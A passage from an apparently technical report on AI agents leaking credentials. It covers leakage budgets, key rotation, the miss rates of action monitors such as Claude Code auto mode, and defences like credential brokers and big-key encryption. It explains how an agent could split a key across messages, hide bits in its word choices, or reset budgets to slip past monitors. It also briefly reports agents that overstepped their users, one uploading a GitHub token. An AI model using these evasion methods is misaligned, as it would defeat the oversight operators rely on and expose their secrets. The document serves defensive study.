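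For some content, the scanner deducts a true upper limit from the leakage budget. For example, it bases the deduction for a block of n Base64 characters on the most they can carry, which is 6n bits. But the scanner looks for encoded blocks, high entropy and text that compresses poorly. An agent can convey about 10 bits by picking one fluent sentence from a thousand equally suitable ones, and that sentence may have none of these features. The ledger therefore relies on estimates. The scanner and the stage that enforces the limit are also among the stages that only keep records by default.

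A refilling bucket limits the rate of leakage, but protecting a credential requires limiting the total. Over a lifetime T, a bucket that starts with b bits and refills at rate ρ allows b + ρT bits. A 32-bit bucket that refills at one bit an hour allows 2,192 bits over 90 days, enough for 17 keys. To stay within 68 bits, it would have to refill at about one bit every 60 hours.

Starting a new conversation does not help an attacker much if the filter keeps its records when it restarts, because the ledger tracks bits by destination. An attacker can leak more by using several destinations. Three destinations with 32-bit buckets can receive 96 bits before any of them refills, and the same attacker may be able to see all three. Metere limits the size of the ledger so that an attacker can't fill the machine's memory with invented destinations. An operator also needs to ensure that a destination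 dropped from a full ledger does not come back with a full bucket.

Eisenach and colleagues say the current version of L3M does not include their proposed information budget. That version limits the number of model calls, bytes and wake-ups.

In the design, data carries labels such as "payroll", and each agent has two totals for each label. One counts the bytes with that label that have entered the agent, such as by reading a file. The other counts all the bytes the agent has sent since it first read data with that label. The agent cannot have leaked more payroll data than it read or more than it sent, so the leak is at most the smaller of the two totals. An agent that read 64 bytes of payroll data and then sent two 50-byte requests has leaked at most 64 bytes of it.

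Limiting what an agent reads helps protect documents, because an agent that has seen one page of a payroll file can't leak the rest, however much it sends. The same limit doesn't protect a credential, because an agent that reads a 128-bit key has the entire secret. Only a limit on the total the agent sends can then keep the leak within 68 bits, and if every message counts at its full size, nine 8-bit characters exceed that budget.

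Eisenach and colleagues therefore also allow smaller charges, provided that they are still upper limits. One method is to charge for a message's length after lossless compression, so routine text uses little of the budget. The guessing bound still applies, because if the compressed messages can never exceed B bits in total, there are fewer than 2^(B+1) possible transcripts. The smallest charge is for choosing from a menu. Picking one of N options uses log₂ N bits, no matter how much the agent read before choosing. The receiver has to know the menu already, since options that the agent wrote itself could contain the secret.

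The same idea applies to a pair of agents. One can read a company's private source code but has no network access, and the other can search the web but cannot read the code. The private agent sends the web agent a question of exactly k bytes. Whatever the web agent then does online can reveal at most 8k bits about the code, because the question is all it received from the private agent. If the private agent held a 128-bit key, one eight-byte question would carry at most 64 bits and fit within the budget, but a second would not fit. The question's length has to be fixed because a variable length would itself carry information. The operator also has to count or prevent any signals sent through the timing and number of messages.

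L3M is the only one of the four designs whose leakage estimates are proven upper limits. The proof assumes that no information bypasses the meters, and the current system does not address side channels. Restarting an agent would not clear its totals, because L3M rebuilds each agent's state from a permanent log. But L3M keeps totals for each agent, not for each key. If ten new agents read the same key from a file, each would start with outgoing totals of zero, so the operator would have to add their totals together.

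**MNC's cumulative budget.** In minimum-necessary communication (MNC), the application's developer writes a list of possible messages with different amounts of detail, and the system picks the one with the lowest estimated risk among those that still let the receiver do its job. A scheduling agent, for example, might send only a free time slot and not the medical reason other slots are taken. One version also keeps a ledger. It scores the risk of everything disclosed so far, with and without the new message, and adds any increase to a running total that may not exceed a budget B.

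The budget B is measured in points on a calibrated risk scale, which have no conversion to bits. Xu and colleagues measured leakage by how much more often an attacking program could guess a private fact from the agents' internal messages than from the public result alone. This measure suits a fact such as the reason for a cancelled meeting, which may have only a few likely values, but it is little help in judging whether someone could reconstruct a 128-bit key.

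The study is still useful for its measurements of what a tight budget costs. Xu and colleagues ran 200 scenarios on each of three small, now dated, open models and repeated them with five different budgets:

| Budget B | Tasks completed | Attacker's gain in accuracy | Cases where the agent declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42.1% | 1.2 points | 24.6% |
| 0.2 | 49.2% | 2.1 points | 17.1% |
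| 0.5 | 54.8% | 3.5 points | 9.4% |
| 1.0 | 56.7% | 4.8 points | 5.2% |
| 2.0 | 56.5% | 6.2 points | 4.7% |

Tightening the budget from 1.0 to 0.1 cut the attacker's gain by three-quarters, but the agents completed about a quarter fewer tasks. Raising it to 2.0 increased leakage without any benefit.

The ledger's benefit is less clear. Without it, the system completed 56.7% of tasks and the attacker gained 3.5 points. With the ledger at the recommended budget of 0.5, leakage was the same and the system completed slightly fewer tasks. In the paper's main comparison, however, the ledger version completed only 47.3% of tasks and the attacker gained 2.6 points. The ledger therefore lowers task success by between 2 and 9 percentage points, and it may reduce leakage only slightly or not at all.

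MNC's restrictions on reuse had a clearer effect. Each message carries rules about who may receive it, whether anyone may store it and when it expires, and a trusted program enforces them. When Xu and colleagues kept the message text the same, forbidden reuse succeeded 99.9% of the time without enforcement and 0.4% with it. Enforcement can therefore reduce the number of people who see a covert message. The ledger depends on the disclosure history it receives, so an application that starts a new history for each session also resets the budget.

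For NIMBUS, Chauhan and Revankar trained a neural network to score how strongly each reply depends on the secrets in the agent's context. The network compares the real context with 16 decoys. The score is high if the reply clearly matches the real context and close to zero if it would fit any of them equally well. NIMBUS adds up the scores, starts removing suspicious words when the total reaches 90% of the leakage budget, and blocks the reply at 100%.

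NIMBUS was tested on 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns each, with four to eight turns in each conversation leaking a little of a secret. With a budget of 10 estimated bits, it caught 90% of the conversations, on average at the ninth turn, and blocked nothing by mistake. LlamaGuard, a classifier that judges each turn separately, caught 12%, and a search for the secret's exact text caught none.

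The comparison supports keeping a total, since no single turn looked suspicious enough. But the evidence is thin. The 90% rate comes from 45 of 50 conversations, which is compatible with a true rate from about 79% to 96%, and Chauhan and Revankar wrote the conversations themselves. They call the results preliminary.

Actual leakage can also exceed the 10-bit budget, because the network's score, like Kaneko and Baldwin's measurements, estimates a lower limit on the leak. With one real context and 16 decoys, the score also cannot exceed log₂ 17, or 4.09 bits, per turn. If an agent revealed a complete 128-bit key in each of two turns, NIMBUS would record at most 8.2 bits and let both through. Chauhan and Revankar rely on other detectors for large leaks like these, and state that a formal guarantee would need a cautious upper estimate or a separate, verified mechanism.

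Short sessions defeat NIMBUS's leakage budget more directly. In the conversations that NIMBUS missed, most of the leaking turns came early and the conversation ended before the leakage total reached the threshold. The total covers only one conversation, so an attacker can also reset it by starting a new one. Chauhan and Revankar acknowledge this and suggest storing the total across sessions. NIMBUS also does not check the arguments that an agent passes to its tools, which is where agents most often use credentials.

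### Spending the budget and then rotating

The lifetime condition requires a separate total for each credential, but none of the four designs keeps one. Such a total would cover every agent, session and destination, survive restarts, and reset only when the issuer revoked the credential.

When such a total reached 68 bits, the operator's software could also rotate the key instead of blocking the agent. The key would then change according to how much could have leaked rather than on fixed dates. An idle agent could keep its key for months, while a busy one might need a new key several times an hour.

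How often the operator must replace the key depends on how many choices the agent has. A 128-bit key lasts for 68 actions if the agent has one free yes-or-no choice per action, and for 13 if it can choose freely among 32 tools. If the agent writes free text that can carry 30 bits per message, the operator would have to replace the key after every second message, which few services could support. An attacker who can inject instructions could also deliberately make the agent use up its leakage budget, which would force constant key replacements or, if the operator blocks the agent instead, shut it down.

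## What miss rate a monitor can be allowed

A leakage budget tight enough to protect a long-lived key would stop most agents from working, so operators also rely on monitors. A monitor is a person, rule or model that inspects an agent's output or actions and can raise an alarm or block them. Its **miss rate**, m, is the share of leak attempts it lets through, and its **false-alarm rate** is the share of harmless actions it flags. The miss rate an operator can tolerate depends heavily on whether each attempt carries the whole credential or only part of it.

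### When one message carries the whole credential

A 128-bit key fits in 22 characters, so one missed message can be enough to lose it. If an agent makes A attempts and the monitor judges each one independently, the monitor catches them all with probability (1−m)^A. The chance of losing the key is therefore

1 − (1−m)^A.

When this chance is small, it is about m × A. An operator who accepts a chance of loss ε therefore needs a miss rate of about ε/A, which is 1 in 100,000 for 1,000 attempts and a 1% chance of loss.

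| Miss rate | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | almost certain |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost certain |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

A thousand attempts is a plausible number. If a support agent handles 1,000 conversations a day and one in a hundred is with an attacker, it will face 1,000 attempts in 100 days.

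A miss rate this low is hard to demonstrate, as is the absence of rare leaks. Testers would need about 300,000 attempts without a miss to establish it with 95% confidence. If a monitor catches all of 1,000 attempts, that shows only that its miss rate is probably below 0.3%.

### Repeated attempts are not independent

The formula treats attempts as independent, but a monitor that applies fixed rules always gives the same verdict on the same message. Suppose a monitor always catches 99 of 100 kinds of attack and never catches the other, so its average miss rate is 1%. An attacker who picks one kind at random and repeats it 1,000 times has only a 1% chance of success, far less than the formula predicts. But an attacker who tries each kind in turn will succeed within 100 attempts, and can then use the kind that worked every time. The average miss rate doesn't show this risk, just as an average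 of 1.28 bits per run didn't show that one agent occasionally revealed its whole key.

Rotating the key doesn't help with this problem, because the attacker still knows what the monitor misses. If many companies use the same monitor, an attacker who finds a gap at one company may be able to use it at all of them until the developer fixes it. The m in the formula should therefore be the miss rate for the best attack the attacker can find, which may be far higher than the average over a test set.

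An operator can also reduce A, the number of attempts. If the operator stops the agent and revokes the key at the first alarm, the attacker's chance of leaking that key is m, however many attempts they planned. If attempts are independent, stopping at the third alarm raises the chance to 1 − (1−m)³, and stopping at the twentieth raises it to 1 − (1−m)²⁰. With a 5% miss rate, these three chances are 5%, 14% and 64%.

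### When the agent spreads the credential over many messages

An agent that sends a key in pieces gives the monitor many chances to notice. If the monitor flags each message independently with probability d, all n messages pass with probability (1−d)^n. If it flags 1% of messages, a set of 128 one-bit messages all pass 28% of the time. If it flags 5%, they all pass about 0.1% of the time.

An attacker who can test 2^40 candidates offline needs only 88 of the 128 bits. The attacker has a 41% chance of getting those 88 bits past the monitor that flags 1% of messages and a 1.1% chance against the one that flags 5%.

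The next table gives the share of messages that a monitor must flag to keep the chance of losing a full 128-bit key to 1%. In the last column, the attacker makes 1,000 attempts, each against a fresh key.

| How the agent sends the key | Share to flag, one attempt | Share to flag, 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 message | 99% | 99.999% |
| 5 messages of up to 30 bits | 60% | 90% |
| 26 messages of up to 5 bits | 16% | 36% |
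| 128 messages of 1 bit | 3.5% | 8.6% |

A monitor can therefore miss more than nine in ten one-bit messages and still meet a target that would require it to catch nearly every leak if each leak took only one message.

These figures assume that the operator revokes the key at the first alarm, which makes a partial leak useless, just as scheduled rotation does. If the operator only blocks the flagged message and lets the agent continue, the agent can resend the missing piece. At a 5% detection rate, the leak would then take about 135 messages instead of 128.

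The operator also has to revoke the key in time. If the monitor has a 5% chance of catching each message, the first alarm comes on average at the 20th message. An agent that sends a one-bit message every minute would then need another 68 minutes to reach 88 bits, so the operator has about an hour to respond. If the agent leaks the whole key in one message, the attacker can use it as soon as it arrives, so the monitor has to block the message before it leaves.

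Spreading a key over many messages helps the leaker only if small pieces are much harder to detect. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of messages that contain a whole key. Splitting the key in two helps only if the monitor misses more than 10% of the halves, because both halves must get through and 10% × 10% = 1%. With 128 pieces, it must miss more than 96.5% of them.

Some monitors do miss that many. LlamaGuard caught only six of the 50 synthetic conversations (12%) that Chauhan and Revankar used to test NIMBUS, their leakage budget. The conversations averaged 6.1 leaking turns each, so if LlamaGuard's verdicts were independent from turn to turn, it flagged only about 2% of those turns. At that rate, a leak over 128 turns would succeed about 7% of the time. This estimate is rough because it is based on only six detections.

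### The square-root law

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message, called the payload, in innocent-looking material, called the cover, such as a photograph. The field's best-known result on spreading a payload is the **square-root law**, under which the largest payload a sender can hide safely grows only as the square root of the cover's size.

Ker (2010) proves a simple version in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*. The cover is a series of n independent bits, each of which is 1 with probability p. The sender hides a payload in b of these positions, chosen at random, and each chosen position is 1 with a different probability, q. If b grows faster than √n, then for large enough n some detector can tell with almost perfect accuracy whether there is a payload. If b grows more slowly than √n, every detector eventually does little better than guessing.

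The law follows from how chance variation grows. Suppose an agent often chooses between two permitted options and normally picks the first 90% of the time. When an action carries one random bit of a key, it picks each option half the time. Sending 128 bits then lowers the expected number of first choices by 128 × 0.4, or about 51. The number also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.3 × √n:

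| Actions | Chance variation (one standard deviation) | Change caused by a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5 | 51 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 51 |
| 100,000 | 95 | 51 |
| 1,000,000 | 300 | 51 |

The change caused by leaking a key is obvious over 1,000 actions but lost in the noise over a million. It equals the noise at about 29,000 actions, which an agent taking 10,000 actions a day reaches in three days. Hiding a one-megabyte document equally well would take about 110 trillion actions, because the document is 62,500 times larger than the key and the number of actions needed grows with the square of the payload's size. Statistical monitoring can therefore protect documents far better than it can protect keys.

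The law has held up outside this simple model. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, by Filler, Ker and Fridrich, extends it to covers in which each element depends on the one before. *The square root law of steganographic capacity*, by Ker and three colleagues, found that it closely matches the performance of real detectors on images. Ker's *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* found the same square-root growth for payloads spread over a batch of separate files, and also shows that using every available file is often a poor choice for the sender.

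The law depends on assumptions that may not hold for agents. One is that the sender and receiver share a secret that tells the receiver where to look. Ker reports that this secret must grow at least in proportion to the payload. Otherwise, an accurate detector exists even for payloads that are safe according to the law. This helps defend against prompt injection, because an attacker who puts the secret in a web page or email also reveals it to any monitor that keeps a copy of what the agent read.

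The square-root law also favours the defender too much by assuming an imperfect sender, whose hidden messages disturb the statistics of the cover. If a sender reproduces those statistics exactly, no detector can see a difference, and the safe payload grows in proportion to n. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises caution about the law for this reason, and traces the conflicting results to a disagreement about which hiding methods are realistic. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) notes that the law can fail when the sender can write the cover as well as alter it.

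An operator should not count on the law to limit a leak, because an agent writes its own messages. Filler, Ker and Fridrich thought perfect hiding unlikely for images because neither the hider nor the detector knows exactly what natural images look like. That reason is weaker for a language model, whose own probabilities define what its ordinary text looks like.

Monitors do better when they combine evidence from many messages. In the incident-routing test by Pandey and colleagues, one monitor used knowledge of how the dishonest sender chose its messages. Given one honest and one dishonest message, it rated the dishonest one as more suspicious 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 16 messages from each sender, this rose to 97.2%. Monitors that looked for general oddities in the text stayed near 50%.

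Even this approach is limited. Pandey and colleagues proved that an agent can leak while its message statistics exactly match an honest agent's. A monitor can check more if it has a trusted record of the private data behind each message. The other remedy is to give the agent fewer choices.

### What developers and researchers have measured

Most published tests cover leaks in a single message or action. Chauhan and Revankar combined NIMBUS with two other detectors. One checks the model's internal activity for signs that it is about to use a credential, and the other checks the output for canary credentials, which are planted fakes. The combination detected 94% of single-turn attacks and raised false alarms on 1.8% of 1,000 harmless prompts. The attacks were a held-out subset of 2,439 prompts from four public collections, and nobody had written them to defeat this system. The paper does not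 give the subset's size. The models were small, open and now dated.

Their figures also show that the detectors' errors overlap. The detector of internal activity missed 12% of attacks on its own, and the system without that detector missed 29%. If these misses were independent, the full system would miss 12% × 29%, or about 3.5%, but it missed 6%. The comparison is approximate because the researchers adjusted the full system separately. Still, an operator who multiplies the miss rates of several monitors will probably underestimate their combined miss rate.

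Without access to the model's internal activity, which most companies that rent a model do not have, the system detected only 71%.

Claude Code's auto mode, a more widely used monitor, replaces most permission prompts with a classifier that reviews actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages. A fast filter, told to err on the side of blocking, first gives a yes-or-no verdict. If it flags an action, the classifier reviews the action again, reasoning in writing before it decides. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into approving an action. It also doesn't see tool results, which keeps most injected text away from it.

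Anthropic tested the classifier on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, some of which put credentials in web addresses. It missed 5.7% of them, but Anthropic does not describe these attempts as adapted to the classifier's weaknesses. The classifier also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic's log of such behaviour includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff.

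In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. A later version should refuse data exfiltration even if the user asks for it, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

In a tougher test described in the same post, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and looked for ones that got through. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the successful attacks, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were adversarial, but the post omits how many there were and whether Apollo adapted them again after the changes.

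A third company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. If every attempt were independent, the true success rate would probably be below 0.4%. If the ten runs of a scenario tend to end the same way, the test amounts to 72 attempts and shows only that the rate is below about 4%. The attacks had been optimised against a different Claude model, and even without auto mode they succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. Since the classifier had almost no successful attacks to stop, the test is better evidence about the models than about the classifier.

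OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer caught 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data, and 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent overstepped. The paper does not give the test set sizes, and it reports that human and automated testers found ways to mislead the reviewer.

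Trajectory Labs' results for Codex were less favourable. Its attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% of the time when the reviewer was on, so about three in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked still did. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, commissioned the test, and OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer. Some attacks may never have reached the reviewer, because it checks only actions that would leave the agent's sandbox, a restricted area in which the agent can work freely.

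Independent testers can get very different results by choosing harder cases. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 deliberately vague requests, such as one to clean up old jobs when similar jobs belonged to someone else. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 unsafe actions, or 81%. The rate was high partly because auto mode allows file edits inside the project without a check, since people can review them later, and these edits made up 93 of the 253 actions in the study. Among the unsafe actions that the classifier did check, it missed 70%.

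These requests were ambiguous rather than hostile, and none tested credential leaks. Ji and colleagues stress that their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, which comes from ordinary work. A monitor's miss rate depends on the cases it is given, and an attacker chooses those cases.

Attacks designed for a particular defence can change the result even more. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) report that a privacy defence which relied on a model's judgement leaked 1.9% to 3.0% of private items under the attacks it was built to resist, and 43.8% to 75.6% under new ones. Their alternative, which puts a fixed check on every action that writes or shares data, leaked at most 3.3% in their tests. That figure may also be too low, because the attacks in those tests targeted the older defences.

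| Monitor and test | Attempts | Missed | False alarms | Attacks aimed at this monitor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chauhan and Revankar, combined system | part of 2,439 public prompts | 6% | 1.8% of 1,000 prompts | no |
| Auto mode, synthetic exfiltration | 1,000 | 5.7% | 0.4% of 10,000 actions | not described as such |
| Auto mode, real overstepping | 52 | 17% | 0.4% of 10,000 actions | no |
| Auto mode, Apollo's attacks after strengthening | not published | 7% | not published | partly |
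| Codex reviewer, prompt injection | not published | 0.7% | about 0.9% of requests that users had approved | not described as such |
| Auto mode, vague requests | 142 | 81% | 19.8% of 111 safe actions | no |

Even the lowest of these miss rates, 0.7%, is 700 times the 1 in 100,000 that the operator in the first example needs. A monitor with that rate would miss at least one of 100 independent attempts about half the time. At a miss rate of 5.7%, the chance of missing at least one reaches about half after 12 attempts.

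### The cost of a lower miss rate

A monitor that flags more actions misses fewer leaks but interrupts more honest work. Anthropic's published figures for its fast filter alone and for the full classifier show this tradeoff. The last column below assumes a person spends three minutes on each false alarm.

| | Missed out of 1,000 exfiltration attempts | False alarms in 10,000 harmless actions | Review time |
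|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 18 | 850 | 42.5 hours |
| Full classifier | 57 | 40 | 2 hours |

Using the fast filter alone would cut misses by about two-thirds and multiply false alarms by 21. For agents that take 10,000 actions a day, reviewing each day's alarms would take one person more than five working days. The miss rate would still be 1,800 times too high to meet the 1% target over 1,000 attempts.

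Most alarms are false because real leak attempts are rare. If one action in 10,000 is a real attempt, about one in 43 alarms from the full classifier is genuine. For the fast filter alone, about one alarm in 870 is genuine.

People who see mostly harmless requests stop looking closely. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, and the rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A monitor that sends every alarm to a person may therefore have a much higher miss rate in practice than its classifier has in testing.

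How much a false alarm disrupts work depends on what follows it. Ending the session after each alarm would often interrupt harmless work, because at a false-alarm rate of 0.4% an agent has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm in 200 harmless actions. Auto mode instead tells the agent to find a safer way to continue, and hands over to a person only after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. That makes false alarms less disruptive, but it gives an attacker more attempts. At a 5.7% miss rate, an attacker who could make independent attempts would succeed 16% of the time before the third block and 69% before the twentieth.

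Automatic key rotation offers a better tradeoff. If the operator's software replaces the key at every alarm and lets the agent continue with the new one, a false alarm delays the task by a few seconds instead of interrupting it. The full classifier would trigger about 40 replacements in 10,000 harmless actions. If the key issuer can handle 850 replacements, the operator could use the more sensitive filter without having anyone review its alarms. Rotation works best against leaks spread over several actions, because each replacement makes the pieces the attacker has already collected useless.

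### When a miss rate of several per cent is good enough

An imperfect monitor is most clearly useful against accidental leaks, because a careless agent does not look for gaps in the monitor or retry until something gets through. If a company's agents would expose 100 credentials a year by mistake, a monitor with a miss rate between 5.7% and 17% would cut that to between about 6 and 17. Since most documented leaks are accidental and in plain text, such a monitor could prevent much of the harm operators now face.

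The monitor may also replace a check that misses more. In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and the testers blocked 13.6%. Auto mode stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped six that auto mode would have allowed. Anthropic says a 17% miss rate is a substantial improvement for users who had switched off permission checks, but arguably a step back for those who review every action carefully. It does not recommend replacing careful human review with auto mode on critical infrastructure.

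A monitor is useful against a deliberate attacker if someone acts on its alarms. At a 5.7% miss rate, an attacker who keeps making independent attempts will set off an average of 16 or 17 alarms before the first success. An operator who investigates the first alarm has a good chance of finding and removing the injected text. Blocking the attempts without investigating only delays the attacker.

A monitor is a poor sole defence against an agent that hides its intentions. Trębacz and colleagues advise against relying on their reviewer to stop such an agent, because the agent could make a request that looks harmless or act where the reviewer does not check. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the user documentation for the reviewer, says that the feature should complement good sandbox design and monitoring, not replace them.

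Frequent attacks can also make losing a key likely even when the operator responds well. Suppose an operator revokes the key at the first alarm, so that each attack gets one attempt, and the monitor misses 5.7% of attempts. The chance of losing a key within a year is then 5.7% with one attack a year and about 50% with one a month. Reducing that chance to 1% with monthly attacks would require a miss rate below 0.09%.

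## Changing the credential instead of the channel

An operator who cannot get a monitor's miss rate below 0.09% can switch to a different kind of credential. The channel's speed is only one variable in the lifetime condition, rT + log₂ G + s < H. A different credential can change the others, or make the secret's safety independent of the channel.

| Change | Effect on the condition |
|---|---|
| A broker keeps the credential away from the agent | rT is zero for that credential |
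| The token works only with a private key that the agent cannot read | the thief also needs the private key, for which rT is zero |
| The token expires sooner | T falls, and so does G if the guessing is online |
| The token permits less | no term changes, but a loss does less damage, so the operator can accept a smaller s |
| The key is enormously long | H rises |
| A planted fake reveals a theft | T ends early, when the operator revokes the real key |

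### An authenticated call through a broker

A credential broker is a trusted program that holds the credential and makes authenticated calls for the agent. Corvic Security Vault, the product that Kenney and colleagues built and tested, is one example. Suppose an agent needs to look up details of a GitHub account:

1. In advance, someone stores a GitHub token in the vault. The vault's record, called a connector, also lists the one service that may receive the token and the part of the request where it belongs.
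2. The agent's code receives the connector's name, which is not secret.
3. The code writes an ordinary request to GitHub, with no credential in it.
4. The request leaves the sandbox in which the code runs. Outside, the broker checks that the destination is the one in the connector.
5. If it is, the broker adds the token and sends the request on.
6. GitHub checks the token and replies, and the reply goes back to the agent.

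The agent can produce as many distinguishable transcripts as before, but they can't depend on a credential it has never read. The attacker's chance is therefore G × 2^(−H), the same as a stranger's. For a GitHub personal access token and 100 online guesses, that is about 2^(−172). The operator also no longer needs to find every channel when counting the agent's choices, because none of them can carry information about the token.

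Kenney and colleagues ran two experiments on 27 September 2026, one with a GitHub connector and one with a connector for FRED, a database of economic statistics. They wrote down the expected result of each probe beforehand. One probe, a logged-in call to GitHub, had to succeed, because a sandbox with no network connection would have passed most of the others.

The remaining probes checked places where the credential should not appear. It was not in the sandbox's 20 environment variables (settings that programs often use to store keys), in 12 common file locations, or in the request as the agent's code saw it. Three echo services, websites that send back whatever they receive, returned no credential. A call to OpenAI's API made while the GitHub connector was attached came back as unauthenticated. All 16 scored probes gave the expected result.

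The call to FRED failed because the vault put the key in a request header, whereas FRED requires it in the address. Nothing leaked, but the agent could not complete its task. Kenney and colleagues report the failure as a reminder that a vault can store a key safely and still use it incorrectly.

This is a company's test of its own product, using 16 hand-picked probes, and the paper states that the result should not be read as a pass rate. The test did not cover redirects, browser tools or a compromised destination. The case for brokers rests mainly on their design, and the experiments add evidence that one product follows that design under ordinary conditions.

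The broker has to run somewhere the agent cannot read. In the Claude Code flaw that Microsoft found, the agent could access the workflow's secrets, so a broker in the same place would not have protected them. A broker also concentrates risk. In June 2024 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, detected unauthorised access to the secrets users had stored for their applications and advised users to replace them.

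### Misuse without theft, and replies that repeat the secret

An agent can still use a key that it cannot copy, so if a prompt injection tells it to delete a repository, the broker will add a valid token to the request. Kenney and colleagues concede this limitation. They scored eight threats by multiplying likelihood and impact, each on a scale of 1 to 5. By their estimate, the vault lowers the score for secrets pasted into prompts from 25 to 4, but the score for prompt injection only from 25 to 12, and for connectors with too many privileges only from 20 to 15. These scores are judgements, but their order is plausible.

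Misuse through a broker is still easier to contain than theft. A thief who copies a key can use it from any machine until it expires, while a hijacked agent has to send every call through the broker, which the operator controls. The broker can log calls, cut them off, and ask a person to approve deletions or bulk exports. It can also apply fixed rules limiting addresses, methods and volumes.

The agent can also leak the data it fetches through the broker, which may include passwords. Some calls, such as a request to create an access token, return a new credential by design, and the agent can leak that too. The broker should either refuse these calls or keep the new credential itself.

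A reply may even repeat the brokered credential, for example in an error message that quotes the failed request. The Corvic test included echo services, but the vault never attached the credential to requests sent to them, so the test doesn't show what happens when an approved service echoes the header containing its credential.

A broker can check for this more reliably than an ordinary scanner because it knows the exact string and does not have to recognise a key by its format. It would miss a copy that the service had transformed. A hostile service could send such a copy deliberately, but it already has the key and doesn't need the agent's help. Logs need the same treatment, and Kenney and colleagues recommend stripping login headers, cookies and signed links from them.

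### Tokens that do not work for a thief

Most API keys are bearer credentials, meaning the service accepts them from anyone. Two OAuth extensions tie a token to a private key, so the token alone is not enough to gain access.

Under RFC 8705, an internet standard from 2020, the client proves that it holds the private key for a certificate when it opens the encrypted connection, and the service accepts only tokens issued for that certificate. Under RFC 9449, from 2023, the client instead includes a short signed statement in the request. The statement contains the request's method and address, the time, a unique number and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the token. The service checks the signature against the public key to which the token is bound.

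A thief who obtains every bit of such a token still has to produce a signature, which takes about 2^128 steps without the private key if it is a 256-bit elliptic-curve key. No covert channel from the agent makes this easier if the private key is kept in a broker or a security chip. If the agent can read the key, the protection nearly disappears, because leaking another 256 bits at one bit per second takes only 4 minutes and 16 seconds.

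An agent that can request signatures might leak a finished signature instead of the key. The signature is 512 bits with the usual elliptic-curve algorithm, and it works for only one HTTP method and URL. RFC 9449 also lets the service issue a random value that the client must include in the signed data, which stops anyone from collecting signatures for later use. If each value lasted one minute, a channel would have to carry more than 8.5 bits per second to deliver a signature in time. But the signature does not cover the body of the request, so a thief who received one in time could change the request's contents.

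Both standards work only with services that support them. For an ordinary API key, an operator can often get a similar but weaker effect by restricting which network addresses may use it. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* describes a case Cloudflare investigated in which attackers had an account-wide token with no address restrictions or rate limit. They made about 400 requests for database copies within an hour, though Cloudflare did not confirm whether any succeeded.

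Narrowing a credential's scope limits the damage from a leak but doesn't change the chance of one. If a read-only token for one project would do a thousandth of the harm of an administrator's token, the operator can accept a thousand times the risk for the same expected loss. That lowers s by 10 bits and raises the offline leakage budget of a 128-bit key from 68 bits to 78. The scope should exclude permission to create accounts or keys, since a thief could use them to keep access after the stolen token stops working.

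Short expiry helps most when the leak is slow. Amazon told SC Media that customers should avoid long-term access keys whenever possible and have their software use temporary ones. But short expiry does little against a thief who has the whole credential and acts quickly, because an hour is long enough to copy a database.

### Keys too large to send

Big-key encryption lets software read the key but makes the key too long to leak. Bellare, Kane and Rogaway designed it in *Big-Key Symmetric Encryption* (2016) to protect against malware that reads a user's key and sends out as much of it as possible.

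This work belongs to the **bounded retrieval model**, which cryptographers introduced in 2006. In this model, an attacker can run any calculation on the secret but can retrieve only a limited number of bits of the result. The honest user must still be able to work quickly by reading only a small part of the secret each time.

To encrypt a message, the user's software picks a fresh random number and uses it to select a few hundred positions in the big key. It reads the bits at those positions and hashes them, together with the random number, into an ordinary 128-bit key. It then encrypts the message with that key and sends the random number with it. The receiver, who has the same big key, looks up the same positions to compute the same 128-bit key.

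The security claim concerns messages encrypted after the leak. Even if malware has sent out half as many bits as the big key contains, however those bits were chosen, the attacker has almost no chance of guessing all the selected bits, because nobody could know their positions in advance.

Suppose the key is one gigabyte, or 8 billion bits, and 4 billion bits about it leak. An attacker who copied half of the key would know half of the selected bits and guess the rest correctly half the time, for an average of 75% right. A better summary of the same length can match about 89% of the key, which is the most that information theory allows. The chance of getting all p selected bits right is then about 0.89^p. With 762 positions, which take up less than 100 bytes, the chance is about 2^(−128), and 2^40 guesses raise it to only 2^(−88). If the leak were only a tenth of the key's length, about 234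 positions would give the same protection.

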